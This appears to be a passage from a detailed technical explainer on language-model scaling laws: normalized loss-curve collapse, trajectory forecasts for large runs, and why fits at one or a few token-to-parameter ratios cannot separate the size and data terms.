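Qiu and colleagues trained transformers of roughly 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict small greyscale images pixel by pixel and the moves of chess games. They also trained simpler networks on an artificial regression problem. They divided each loss curve by its own final loss. In all three cases, the curves for different model sizes collapsed onto one another when the learning rate decayed. For as much as the last half of training, the differences between model sizes were smaller than those between repeated runs of one size. This is possible because a run that is unlucky early on usually stays a little worse to the end, so dividing by the final loss removes much of the bad luck.

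The curves can also show faults that are hard to see in the final losses. For the chess models, the compute-optimal number of tokens grew as N^1.02. When Qiu and colleagues scaled the number of training tokens as N^1.2 instead, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the normalized curves no longer overlapped.

Bergsma and colleagues tested the effect under conditions closer to those of a commercial developer, changing width, depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay together. Their Celerity family has five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, each trained at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. The curves collapsed tightly at 80 tokens per parameter. At 20, small gaps appeared early in training, which they attribute to warmup taking up a different share of each run. At 234, the larger models' training loss fell below the shared curve late in training, while their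 loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections.

The loss curves of Meta's Llama 2 models don't collapse onto a single curve. Meta trained all sizes on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the token-to-parameter ratio ranges from about 29 for the 70-billion-parameter model to almost 290 for the 7-billion one. The weight-decay timescale τ also varies.

The shared curve can help detect training faults and choose hyperparameters. In one Celerity run with 1.8 billion parameters, the raw loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, but comparison with the 500-million-parameter model's curve showed that the problem began near 60%, around when the run restarted on different hardware settings. The cause was a numerical fault in the code that computed the loss. Aligning the first 10% to 30% of a run with a predicted curve was also enough to pick nearly the best weight decay for two larger models.

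The two groups found different best values for the offset L₀. Qiu and colleagues' curves collapsed best when L₀ was the estimated irreducible loss. Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment with L₀ = 0, which is hard to reconcile with the additive law. In the example above, an offset of zero would give halfway values of 1.041 and 1.021 for the two models instead of nearly equal ones. Bergsma and colleagues left the reason zero worked best for future work. One difference between the studies is that they used training loss on text, while Qiu and colleagues used test loss on images, chess and regression.

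### Predicting a whole run

The Meta team treats the offset as a number to fit, choosing whichever value brings the curves closest together. Rearranging the definition of Φ and using a compute law for the final loss then gives the trajectory law in *Universal scaling law*:

L(x) = (1 − Φ(x)) × L₀ + Φ(x) × (E + aC^(−b))

C is the compute of the full run, and E, a and b are the coefficients of a compute law at one ratio. At the end of training, Φ is 1 and the formula reduces to that compute law. At any earlier fraction of training, the formula is another compute law with the same exponent b but a different floor and height. Losses from the middle of a run can therefore help fit the coefficients.

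The law has a second offset, in time. Training begins with a burn-in period that doesn't follow the later pattern, and it lasts a roughly constant number of steps, not a constant share of the run. The Meta team starts counting x after this period. In one set of experiments at 20 tokens per parameter, with about a million tokens per step, the best offset was 266 steps, which is 1.4% of the run for a 1-billion-parameter model but 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Leaving out this offset increased the mean squared spread between curves by a factor of 27 to 220.

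Φ can be a table of measured values, but the team also derived a formula for it from the theory of convex optimization, which studies loss surfaces with a single valley. Φ(x) is proportional to

P + 1/(S(x) + Q) + R × s(x)

where s(x) is the learning rate as a share of its peak, S(x) is its running total, and P, Q and R are fitted constants. The middle term shrinks as training covers more distance, and the last one is the noise at the current learning rate. Using one R for all sizes is an assumption that the theory doesn't guarantee.

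### Three tests

| Models | Sizes used in the fit | Target | Mean deviation | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-style mixture-of-experts | 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 0.16% | under 0.5% |
| OLMo models from DataDecide, one training text | 10 million to 1 billion parameters | the same runs | 0.31% to 1.32% | 3.49% to 6.87% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | about 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters, plus three early checkpoints | 80 billion active parameters | 0.34% | 0.68% |

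For the first test, the Meta team trained its own models and forecast the largest model's validation loss throughout training. Removing the time offset raised the mean error to 0.71%, and also setting L₀ to the irreducible loss raised it to 1.06%. The extrapolation is short because, at a fixed ratio, the 7-billion-parameter run takes only about 2.8 times the compute of the 4.16-billion-parameter run.

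The DataDecide models, which Magnusson and colleagues had trained at a nominal 100 tokens per parameter, cover a much wider range. With Dolma 1.7 as the training text, the loss curves of ten model sizes collapsed onto one curve on each of 11 validation sets. The table gives the range of deviations across those sets. The deviations are not forecast errors, because the law was fitted using the same runs. The team repeated the analysis for the other 24 training texts, for 2,750 curves in all, but gave numerical errors only for Dolma 1.7.

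The third test extrapolates furthest. Microsoft's ladder had models of 18, 24, 30, 36 and 42 layers, all smaller than the 102-layer MAI-Base-2. Microsoft trained them on repeated passes through the text and matched the amount of repetition across run lengths. The Meta team used Microsoft's published compute law unchanged and fitted only Φ and the offsets. They fitted these to the ladder and the first three of MAI-Base-2's 95 published checkpoints, which all came before 23% of training. The forecast covered the other 92 checkpoints, reaching about 130 times the compute of the largest ladder model, and its final loss was within 0.3% of the actual loss.

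This forecast was made after Microsoft had published the results, and it tested the shape of the curve more than the compute law. The percentage errors also make it look more accurate than it was, as they did for Olmo 3. At MAI-Base-2's compute, Microsoft's law gives a loss of about 0.80 nats, of which only about 0.11 is reducible. An error of 0.3% in the loss is therefore about 2% of the reducible part, which is still good for such a long extrapolation.

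### When the collapse holds

Besides the fixed ratio, the learning-rate schedule must have the same shape in every run, whether cosine, linear, or a plateau followed by a decay. The learning rate η and weight decay λ must also change with the number of steps T. *Universal scaling law* divides both by the square root of T, but other rules work too. In Celerity, η falls as T^(−1/3) and λ as T^(−2/3), and in DataDecide the effective learning rate falls as 1/T while the weight decay is constant. All of these rules keep the product ηλT, the inverse of the timescale τ, the same for every model size.

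The curves can collapse even when the settings aren't optimal. The Meta team tried starting values from 0.25 to 2.5 times the optimum, and the curves collapsed in each case. Collapse seems to show only that the settings scale consistently, though Qiu and colleagues and Bergsma and colleagues both present it as a sign of well-chosen settings. The curves still collapse if the learning rate is wrong by the same factor at every size, but they separate if the error grows with size.

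The recipe also recommends a minimum model size, which is 2 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter and 1 billion at 100. Nearly all the DataDecide models in the tests are smaller than this, which may account for some of their larger deviations.

### Same shape, different losses

The Meta team found the collapse in dense LLaMA-3-style models and Qwen3-style mixture-of-experts models, with or without shared input and output embeddings, and in the OLMo models. It also held when they varied the width-to-depth ratio tenfold.

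In each case, the curves that coincide belong to one family. Dividing by the final loss removes the information needed to compare families, because Φ in the simple formula depends only on the exponent, the ratio k and the quotient B/A. If one family had twice the A and twice the B of another, its reducible loss would be twice as high at every size, but their normalized curves would be identical. Subtracting the irreducible loss removes any difference in that too. The fitted compute laws do differ, with an exponent b of 0.091 for the Meta team's Qwen3-style models and 0.177 for Microsoft's ladder, although different estimates of the irreducible loss may explain part of that gap.

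The shape of a loss curve may carry over between model families better than its level. Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity with their earlier models at 20 tokens per parameter and similar values of τ. The normalized curves roughly coincided, even though the two sets of models differed in training text, vocabulary, passage length and several parts of the architecture. However, Celerity's 900-million-parameter model was closer to the older 610-million one than to the older 1.7-billion one, although its τ lay between theirs.

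A developer could therefore perhaps borrow Φ from another family trained at the same ratio, but would still need its own runs to find E, a and b. At a different ratio, Φ also changes. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a formula for how the curve varies with τ and the ratio, using only 111-million-parameter models. The formula closely predicted the curves of a 3.3-billion-parameter model, and letting its coefficients vary cut the average error by two thirds compared with keeping them fixed. But the formula predicts only the normalized curve, not the final loss at the new ratio.

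## What runs at one or a few ratios cannot determine

Runs at one token-to-parameter ratio can't determine how much of the loss belongs to the size term and how much to the data term, as the failed five-coefficient fit to the DataDecide models showed. Spreading out the ratios fixes this. But even with several ratios, if the runs cover a narrow range of model sizes or token counts, a coefficient and its exponent can change together with little effect on the predicted losses. Widening those ranges reduces this problem.

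### Two fits that agree at one ratio

On a fixed-ratio line, D = kN. If α also equals β, the additive law becomes

L = E + ψ/N^α, where ψ = A + Bk^(−α)

A and B now appear only inside ψ. Runs of three or more sizes determine ψ, α and E, but every pair of A and B with the same ψ fits the runs equally well. This is the one-curve compute law from before, written in terms of N instead of C.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.35 and every run has 20 tokens per parameter, so that k^(−α) is about 0.35. Here are two fits with the same ψ:

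| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 800 |
| B | 1,400 | 544 |
| ψ at 20 tokens per parameter | 991 | 991 |
| Reducible loss, 1 billion parameters, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of it due to the size term | 50% | 81% |
| Reducible loss, 1 billion parameters, 2 tokens per parameter | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| Reducible loss, 1 billion parameters, 200 tokens per parameter | 0.51 | 0.63 |
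| Compute-optimal ratio | 19 | 0.3 |

The two fits predict the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter for a model of any size, so runs at that ratio cannot show which is better. At 200 tokens per parameter, their predictions differ by 0.12 nats, about a fifth of the reducible loss. The first fit implies that the ladder was almost exactly compute-optimal, while the second implies that every model in it trained on about 60 times too much text.

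*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, by Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, analyzes this problem in detail and warns against using a single-ratio fit to divide the reducible loss between model size and data. A study with only one ratio should report the combined coefficient, ψ.

Real exponents are rarely exactly equal, so in principle the runs can separate the two terms. But when the exponents are as close as the re-fitted Chinchilla ones, the signal is too small to measure.

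Varying the ratio doesn't always separate A and B either. On the compute-optimal path, D grows as N^(α/β), so the ratio changes with model size whenever the exponents differ. But B/D^β is the same multiple of A/N^α at every size, so the two terms merge just as they do at a fixed ratio. Kricheli and colleagues prove that A and B are inseparable on any such path. A developer who trains each model at its own optimum therefore can't recover A and B from the final losses, even though each model has a different ratio.

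### Coefficients and exponents that compensate

The second weakness is the difficulty of separating A from α, or B from β, within a single term. The logarithm of the size term is ln A − α ln N, a straight line in ln N with slope −α and intercept ln A. The intercept is the value at ln N = 0, which corresponds to a model with one parameter. Models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters only cover ln N from 17.7 to 21.1, far from zero, so a slight change in the fitted slope moves the intercept a lot.

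If α changes, A must also change to keep the size term A/N₀^α constant at a typical size N₀. For the range above, N₀ is about 270 million, and raising α by 0.01 requires raising A by about 21%. Similarly, with token counts centered on 20 billion, raising β by 0.01 requires raising B by 27% to keep B/D^β constant.

The irreducible loss E can absorb much of the remaining mismatch. The table below starts from the re-fitted Chinchilla values for E, A and α, then raises α by 0.05 and adjusts A and E to compensate. It shows E + A/N^α, the loss that would remain with unlimited training text:

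| Parameters | E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348 | E = 1.890, A = 1,094, α = 0.398 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.830 | 2.837 |
| 270 million | 2.378 | 2.371 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.127 | 2.135 |
| 100 billion | 1.889 | 1.936 |

A has more than doubled, yet the two curves stay within 0.008 nats of each other over a thirtyfold range of sizes. At 100 billion parameters they differ by 0.047 nats, about 65% of the first fit's size term of 0.072 nats.

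Volkova and colleagues saw this trade-off in their OLMo-2 and LLaMA-style experiments, which trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters at 30, 50, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. When they refit the law with one run left out at a time, the coefficients moved along these curves. They attribute this to the form of the law and the narrow ranges of N and D. The fitted exponents of two recipes can therefore differ even if their loss curves are nearly the same, so comparing exponents is a poor way to compare recipes.

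The two published fits to the Chinchilla runs differ in much the same way. B is five times larger in the re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues than in the 2022 fit, but the larger β and E compensate for this near the data. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the 2022 coefficients give a loss of 2.635 and the re-fit gives 2.633. At 1 trillion tokens, farther from the data, the predictions are 2.21 and 2.26. A search that stopped too early could therefore produce a plausible fit that implies a quite different best ratio.

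*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the recovered Chinchilla data and gets A = 477.8, α = 0.3473, B = 2,143.6 and β = 0.3672. Compared with the Besiroglu values, A and α are slightly lower and B and β slightly higher, as the trade-off predicts. The paper also fits a separate curve in D for each model size. The data exponents mostly range from 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. The trade-off alone could produce this wide spread, because each curve has only a few points to determine its own floor, coefficient and exponent, though the data exponent might also depend on model size.

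### How fast the problem grows as the exponents approach each other

Kricheli and colleagues measure the first weakness with the Jacobian of the fit, a table with one row per run and one column per coefficient. Each entry is how much that run's predicted loss changes per unit change in that coefficient. They use residuals instead of predicted losses, which only reverses the sign. In the additive law, the entry for A is N^(−α) and the entry for B is D^(−β).

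On a fixed-ratio line, the B entry can be rewritten as

(kN)^(−β) = k^(−β) × N^(−α) × N^(α−β)

The first factor is the same for every run and the second is the A entry, so the two columns differ in shape only through N^(α−β). If the exponents are equal, this factor is 1, one column is a multiple of the other, and any change in A can be cancelled exactly by a change in B. If the exponents differ by ε = 0.06, the factor varies by only about 18% between the smallest and largest models in the experiments, which have 5 million and 77 million parameters.

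The fit can separate A from B only through the part of the B column that no multiple of the A column can reproduce. For small gaps, the length of this part is proportional to ε. The matrix J^T J, where J is the Jacobian, measures how strongly the squared error reacts to small changes in the coefficients. Its largest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the error grows fastest, and its smallest to the direction in which it grows slowest. In the block for A and B, the smallest eigenvalue is proportional to the square of the leftover length, so it shrinks as ε² while the largest stays about the same. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, therefore grows as 1/ε².

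The square root of the condition number is how many times more uncertain the worst-determined combination of A and B is than the best-determined one. For the 14 model sizes in the Chinchilla experiments and an exponent gap of 0.06, roughly the gap in the 2022 fit, the condition number on a single line is between 1,000 and 10,000. The split between A and B is then 30 to 100 times less certain than the sum ψ. The re-fitted Chinchilla exponents are 0.018 apart, which would make the condition number roughly 11 times higher.

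These figures treat α, β and E as known. When all five coefficients are free, a numerical calculation gives a confidence interval for A on one Chinchilla line that is about 10,000 times as wide as the one for ψ. The paper's proven lower bound on the ratio of these widths is only 0.16 at this gap, so the theorem establishes how the uncertainty grows but gives little information about its size at realistic exponents.

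More runs at the same ratio don't change the condition number, because they shrink all the uncertainties together. Using a different measure of error, such as weighted least squares or differences in logarithms, doesn't change it either, as long as no run gets a weight near zero or far above the others. The same growth rate holds for the Kaplan formula, for a version of the additive law that allows for repeated text, and for a formula that Droppo and Elibol proposed in 2021, though the gap is defined slightly differently in each. For the Kaplan formula, the gap is 1 − α_N/α_D, or 0.20 with the published exponents, which makes it the best conditioned of these laws.

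Adding a term that couples model size and data, such as F/(N^a D^b), makes a law's parameters even harder to determine from runs at a single token-to-parameter ratio. At a fixed ratio, the term becomes one more power of N, so the fit has to separate three powers of N from the same curve instead of two. A coupled law therefore needs more varied ratios than the additive law does, and three ratios may be the minimum.

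The paper also proves that, as the exponent gap goes to zero, a ladder of runs at one ratio gives a larger expected prediction error than a set of runs spread over both size and tokens. This holds for any test set that includes other ratios, when the correct law is fitted to noisy losses from each design. The proof does not compare designs with two or more ratios to a grid.

### A threshold for the spread of ratios

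With several ratios, the columns for A and B differ even if the exponents are equal, because k^(−β) changes from line to line. The condition number then depends mainly on how much it changes. For a design that trains the same model sizes at every ratio, Kricheli and colleagues derive a test that needs only the planned ratios and a rough value of β:

V ≥ (1 + M)² / κ

V is the variance of k^(−β) across the ratios, M is the mean of k^(−2β), and κ is the highest acceptable condition number. They use κ = 100, which keeps the uncertainty of the worst-determined combination of A and B within about ten times that of the best-determined one.

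With ratios of 20 and 400 and β = 0.28, the values of k^(−β) are 0.432 and 0.187. Their variance V is 0.0151, which exceeds the right-hand side of 0.0123, so the design passes. With ratios of 20 and 100, V is 0.0061, below the required 0.0128, so the design fails. A single ratio always fails because its variance is zero. Adding ratios between the two extremes usually lowers V, so a design with many ratios can be worse than one with only the two outermost.

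They applied the test to published work, starting with 206 candidate papers. Most either had a law in one variable or no fitted law at all, and 24 had a law in both N and D and ratios that could be recovered. Of these, 11 passed and 13 failed. The table gives the estimated condition number for some designs that have already come up:

| Design | Distinct ratios | Tokens per parameter | Condition number | Result |
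|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla runs | 151 | 0.04 to 341 | 12 | Pass |
| Choshen and colleagues, Pythia models | 243 | 0.9 to 4,284 | 27 | Pass |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 34 | 0.03 to 56,000 | 48 | Pass |
| *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* | 12 | 10 to 10,000 | 59 | Pass |
| Bhagia and colleagues, OLMo ladder | 4 | 20 to 200 | 210 | Fail |
| Volkova and colleagues | 4 | 30 to 200 | 380 | Fail |
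| Magnusson and colleagues, DataDecide | 1 | 100 | Infinite | Fail |

The same formula gives about 160 for the Olmo 3 grid described earlier, which has ratios from 10 to 160 and a β of 0.21. That would also be a narrow failure.

Most failures are of this kind. Nine of the ten designs that failed with more than one ratio have condition numbers between 120 and 380, so their split between size and data is weakly determined but not meaningless. The tenth has four ratios between 130 and 178 characters per parameter and a condition number of 32,000. Conclusions that depend on the split need the most caution. Hu and colleagues (2024), for example, recommended 192 tokens per parameter from a fit to ratios between 10 and 60. Li and colleagues point out that the sizes and token counts a group picks can give a range of ratios too narrow to contain the true optimum.

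The count of 11 to 13 is approximate. The proof assumes that every ratio has the same model sizes, which is true of only six of the 24 designs, and all six failed. For the other 18, the test is a rule of thumb. The over-training study by Gadre and colleagues (2025) passes with a condition number of 94 if its two ratios, 20 and 320, count equally. But four of its five runs are at 20, and weighting the ratios by their number of runs raises the condition number to 108, which fails. One other design also changes from pass to fail when weighted this way. By contrast, 14 designs would pass if β = 0.28 were used for every paper instead of the paper's own exponent.

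The condition number also depends partly on the units of B. With β = 0.28, ratios of 1 and 20 give an estimated condition number of about 30, while ratios of 20 and 400 give about 80. Yet the ratios in both pairs differ by a factor of 20, and both pairs determine A with the same precision. The information comes from the spread between the ratios, and a condition-number cutoff of 100 is a convention.

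A fit can pass the test and still be unreliable, because the test covers only A and B and not their trade-offs with the exponents and E. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted the additive law to four published ladders, including the Chinchilla runs and one for Llama 3, using a standard search from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other coefficients that matched the runs at least as well and extended all the fits along the line D = 20N to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

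Part of that range comes from poor optimization, since the standard search ended with errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But better searching doesn't remove the problem, because two fits on an artificial ladder were both provably within 1% of the minimum and still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute. Wide coverage of ratios is necessary to separate the effects of size and data, but the Chinchilla runs, which easily pass the ratio test, show that it doesn't make a long extrapolation safe.

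### A grid against a fan of twelve ratios

To test the theory, Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small LLaMA-style models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, on five text collections: C4 and RedPajama (both filtered web text), Wikipedia, peS2o (academic papers) and Cosmopedia (synthetic educational text). For each collection they compared two designs, each with 120 runs and the same ten model sizes. In the first, which they call collinear, they trained every model size at 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. On a plot of N against D, these runs form a fan of lines through the origin. In the second, they trained every model size on the same 12 token counts, from about 10 million to 276 million, which makes a rectangular grid.

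The four laws were fitted to both designs and tested on the same held-out runs, which had larger models or more tokens than the runs used for fitting.

| | Fan | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter | 1 to 5 | about 0.2 to 55 |
| R² on the fitted runs | 0.985 | 0.953 |
| R² on the held-out runs | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Typical held-out error (nats) | 0.237 | 0.156 |

The fan fitted its own runs better, as measured by R² (the share of the variation in loss that the fitted law accounts for), but predicted new runs worse. The grid had the lower held-out error in 1,460 of 1,500 comparisons, or 97.3%. Its advantage came mostly from held-out runs off the fan, where it had the lower error in 98.7% of comparisons. On held-out runs that continued the fan's lines, the figure was 72.1%, and on Wikipedia and RedPajama it was about half.

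The 1,500 comparisons come from 50 distinct combinations of text collection, law and training epoch, each repeated with 30 random seeds for the curve-fitting search. The seeds don't involve any new training, so the comparisons are not independent experiments. The grid did better in 49 of the 50 combinations, which is still a consistent result, but it comes from one set of trained models on five collections.

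A bigger reservation is that the grid covered a much wider range of ratios than the fan. The fan's condition number in the ratio test is about 250 at β = 0.28, so its failure fits the theory. But the experiment doesn't show whether the grid won because of its shape or because of its spread. The grid's advantage was smaller when the researchers paired each of the 4,095 possible subsets of the 12 ratios with a grid that had the same number of runs over the same range. Among the subsets that failed the ratio test, the grid won 68.5% of the time with the additive law, 80.6% with the Kaplan formula and 57.4% with the Droppo–Elibol formula. With the additive law, it won about half the time on academic papers and synthetic text.

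Ill-conditioning doesn't explain all of the difference either. The Kaplan formula had the lowest condition numbers but predicted especially badly off the fan. Kricheli and colleagues attribute this to bias, meaning that the formula has the wrong shape for these losses. A fit to the wrong formula can predict badly at new ratios even when the runs determine its coefficients well.

The models are also unusual in that embeddings make up between 67% and 99% of their parameters, because the vocabulary has 100,277 tokens. One single-layer model has 19.4 million parameters, about 19.3 million of them in its embeddings. Tokens per parameter therefore means something different here than in a model with billions of parameters. The models also read at most 256 tokens at a time, and the researchers fitted training loss over three passes through the text. Even the grid's typical held-out error, 0.156 nats,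 is several times the error of the Olmo 3 forecasts.

The coefficients from the better design were not trustworthy either. On Wikipedia, the additive fit to the fan implies compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.36 and the fit to the grid implies C^0.68, while the Chinchilla result is close to C^0.5. The grid fit also put the irreducible loss at zero, the lowest value the search allowed, but the irreducible loss of text must be above zero.

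### The same comparison on public runs

Kricheli and colleagues then repeated the comparison on runs trained and published by other groups. They found ten suitable releases from nine studies. Five contain the final losses of 984 complete runs, including the Chinchilla and OLMo ladder runs, and the other five contain losses recorded during training. The largest model has 175 billion parameters, but most of the data come from much smaller ones.

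Within each release, they grouped runs into windows of neighboring model sizes and held out the 15% of runs with the lowest token-to-parameter ratios and the 15% with the highest. From the rest they drew two equal-sized sets, one with ratios within a factor of two of each other and one scattered over a grid, and fitted the additive and Kaplan laws to each. The fits to the grid sets predicted the held-out runs better in 47% of comparisons on the five releases with complete runs and in 50% on all ten.

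This doesn't directly contradict the theory, since nearly all the sets in these comparisons were too narrow to get the condition number down to 100. With looser limits of 10,000 or more, only the grid passed in some cases, and it won between 53% and 76% of those. When both sets passed, the narrower one did slightly better on the five releases with complete runs. A grid therefore seems to help only when its ratios are much more varied.

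A regression supports this reading, though not consistently. On the five releases, the ratio of the narrow set's error to the grid's rose by 40% for every tenfold increase in the grid's advantage on the ratio test, with a 95% interval of 24% to 52%. On all ten releases, the increase was 4%, with an interval of −10% to 21%. For windows centered on models of 1 billion parameters or more, the increase on the five releases was 28%, but the interval again included zero.

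The researchers disclose that they changed the analysis plan six times, four of them after seeing results. One change added two releases to the main group after an early estimate from three studies was 8%, with an interval that included zero. They decided on each change before computing the new numbers, but the 40% figure deserves less confidence than its interval suggests. It is still unknown whether the ratio test predicts errors for models with billions of parameters.

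### Choosing the ratios

The recipe in the paper by Kricheli and colleagues is to train at two ratios that are far apart. The developer picks the lower ratio and looks up how many times higher the other must be, given a rough value of β. For a condition number of 100, the smallest multiples are:

| Lower ratio | β = 0.28 | β = 0.35 | β = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
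| 20 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 19.7 |
| 50 | 37 | 120 | 13,000 |

If the lower ratio is 20, the higher one should therefore be between 270 and 400, depending on β. Each ratio should get half the runs, with the same model sizes at both, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The very large figure in the last row is partly due to the dependence on units described above, and a design that does poorly in the table can still be sound.

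The quick test ignores the factor N^(α−β) and can be wrong in either direction, so the final step is to compute the exact condition number of the planned runs. This takes only their sizes, their token counts and guesses for α and β. For the ten sizes in their experiment, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the ratios 20 and 100 fail the quick test with an estimate of 208, but the exact value is 80. The ratios 1 and 5 pass with an estimate of 88, but the exact value is 148. The ratios 20 and 400 have an exact value of 27.

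The exact check depends on the guess for the exponents, so a cautious developer would try several guesses. In the paper's example, ten models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters are trained at each of two ratios, with β = 0.35. If α is 0.41, the exact condition number is 21 for the pair of ratios 20 and 400, and 55 for the pair 20 and 100. If α is also 0.35, the condition numbers are 86 and 203, and only the wider pair passes the check.

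Two ratios are enough to separate A from B if the additive law is correct, but they provide little evidence on whether it is. A third ratio between them lets the developer check whether the law fits there too, but the ratios must then span a wider range to pass the quick test. With a lowest ratio of 20 and β = 0.35, the highest must be about 40 times the lowest, compared with 15 times for two ratios.

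No one has yet trained models with this design to see how well it forecasts. The design follows from the algebra, and the models in the experiment had between about 0.2 and 55 tokens per parameter. The 20 runs in the example would take about 3.9 × 10^21 operations, three quarters of the compute of the OLMo ladder. The ten runs at 400 tokens per parameter would account for 95% of those operations.

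## Predicting the loss at ratios outside the fitted range

Developers who plan to over-train a model often have to forecast its loss from runs at lower token-to-parameter ratios. The additive law can forecast this loss well, but it is much worse at identifying the best ratio.

### The law in terms of compute and ratio

The one-curve compute law from before also covers changes in the ratio. With equal exponents, and with M standing for the ratio D/N, it is

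L = E + (6/C)^(α/2) × (A·M^(α/2) + B·M^(−α/2))

At the compute-optimal ratio, M* = (B/A)^(1/α), both terms in the bracket equal √(AB). Measuring M in multiples of M* turns the bracket into

√(AB) × [(M/M*)^(α/2) + (M/M*)^(−α/2)] = 2√(AB) × cosh((α/2)·ln(M/M*))

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh x, is the average of e^x and e^−x. It equals 1 at x = 0 and rises slowly at first, as 1 + x²/2. The law is then

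L = E + R(C) × cosh((α/2)·ln(M/M*)), with R(C) = 2√(AB) × (6/C)^(α/2)

R(C) is the lowest reducible loss achievable with budget C, and the cosh factor gives the proportional increase from using another ratio. With α = 0.35, the reducible loss is 8% higher at ten times the best ratio and 34% higher at a hundred times. These increases are slightly larger than with the exponents of one third used earlier.

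With unequal exponents, the penalty at m times the best ratio is [β·m^(α/2) + α·m^(−β/2)] / (α + β), which is slightly lopsided but has nearly the same shape. The size of the penalty depends on the exponents, and several published fits have smaller ones than Chinchilla:

| Fit | α and β | Penalty at 10 times M* | Penalty at 100 times M* | Ratios within 1% of the lowest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
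| Chinchilla runs, re-fitted | 0.348 and 0.366 | 8.5% | 35% | M*/2.2 to 2.2M* |
| Gadre and colleagues, RedPajama | 0.272 (both) | 4.9% | 20% | M*/2.8 to 2.8M* |
| Olmo 3 | 0.25 and 0.21 | 3.6% | 15% | M*/3.4 to 3.4M* |

### Why the best ratio is hard to locate

The minimum of a curve this flat is hard to find with noisy measurements. Dey and colleagues trained models of 111 million, 256 million and 590 million parameters at ratios around 20. The losses hardly changed between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, and the best results for all three sizes fell between 20 and 30. Repeated runs at this scale differed by about 0.35%, so most of the differences between ratios were within the noise. In the earlier example of a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, 0.35% of the loss is 1.2% of the reducible loss. With α = 0.35, an error of that size can shift the measured optimum by a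 factor of 2.5 in either direction, so if the true optimum is 20, the measured one could be anywhere from 8 to 49.

More runs reduce random noise but not systematic errors, which can move the apparent optimum just as far. In the same example, an error that grows by about 0.01 nats (0.4% of the loss) with each doubling of the ratio moves the apparent optimum by a factor of two. Training settings that suit one ratio better than another could produce such an error.

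The way a group counts parameters can have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law after adding a constant to the size of every Chinchilla model, or subtracting one. With constants of up to 40 million parameters, almost the size of the smallest model, the fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. Adding a constant makes the small models look proportionally larger, so the same fall in loss happens over a narrower range of sizes and the fitted exponent rises. If β stays at 0.37, each tenfold increase in model size cuts the best ratio by about two thirds at the lower α and doubles it at the higher one. Multiplying every size by the same factor left α almost unchanged and shifted the best ratio equally at all budgets. Including or excluding embeddings is more like adding or subtracting a constant than multiplying by a factor, because embeddings are a larger share of small models.

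*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two collections of web text, compared with Chinchilla's 20. The best ratio did not change noticeably with compute or with how the text was selected. The difference from Chinchilla may be real, because the training text was different, but it matters little in practice. With α = 0.35, training at 20 when the optimum is 10 raises the reducible loss by 0.7%.

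### A forecast from five small runs

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues ran the best-known test of extrapolation to a high ratio in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), at ratios from 5 to 640. When they plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes, the runs at each ratio lay on a straight line and the lines were roughly parallel, as the compute-and-ratio form predicts.

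The standard fit used only five of these runs. Four used models with 11 million, 79 million, 154 million and 411 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth used the 11-million-parameter model at 320. The fit assumes equal exponents, which leaves four unknowns (E, α, A and B). The runs at 20 tokens per parameter determine E, α and the combined size of the two terms, and the run at 320 separates A from B.

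From these five runs they forecast two much larger ones trained on RedPajama:

| | Largest model in the fit | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 411 million | 1.4 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Tokens | 8.2 billion | 900 billion | 138 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 640 | 20 |
| Compute relative to all five runs | 0.8 | about 300 | about 240 |
| Error in predicted loss | | 0.7% | 0.7% |

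This is the main evidence that the additive law extrapolates. The published coefficients give a loss of about 2.54 nats for the first target, of which 0.70 is reducible, so the error is about 2.5% of the reducible part. By the same coefficients, a compute law that ignores the ratio and is fitted only at 20 tokens per parameter would have predicted a loss about 0.11 nats too low, an error of 4% of the total loss.

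The forecast extrapolated less in the ratio than in the other quantities. The highest ratio in the fit was 320, half that of the target, and at equal compute the fitted reducible loss is only 5% higher at 640 than at 320. The target's token count was 110 times the largest in the fit. The second target was also not a fully independent test, because Gadre and colleagues had already seen that the trend through the four small models predicted the loss of models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. They saw this on another text mixture, where they had compared 435 configurations at that ratio to choose the four.

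When the law was fitted to more runs, up to 29 RedPajama models, the prediction error for the 1.4-billion-parameter target tended to fall with both the number of runs and the compute spent on them. The five standard runs gave a low error for the compute they used.

### Where the forecasts failed

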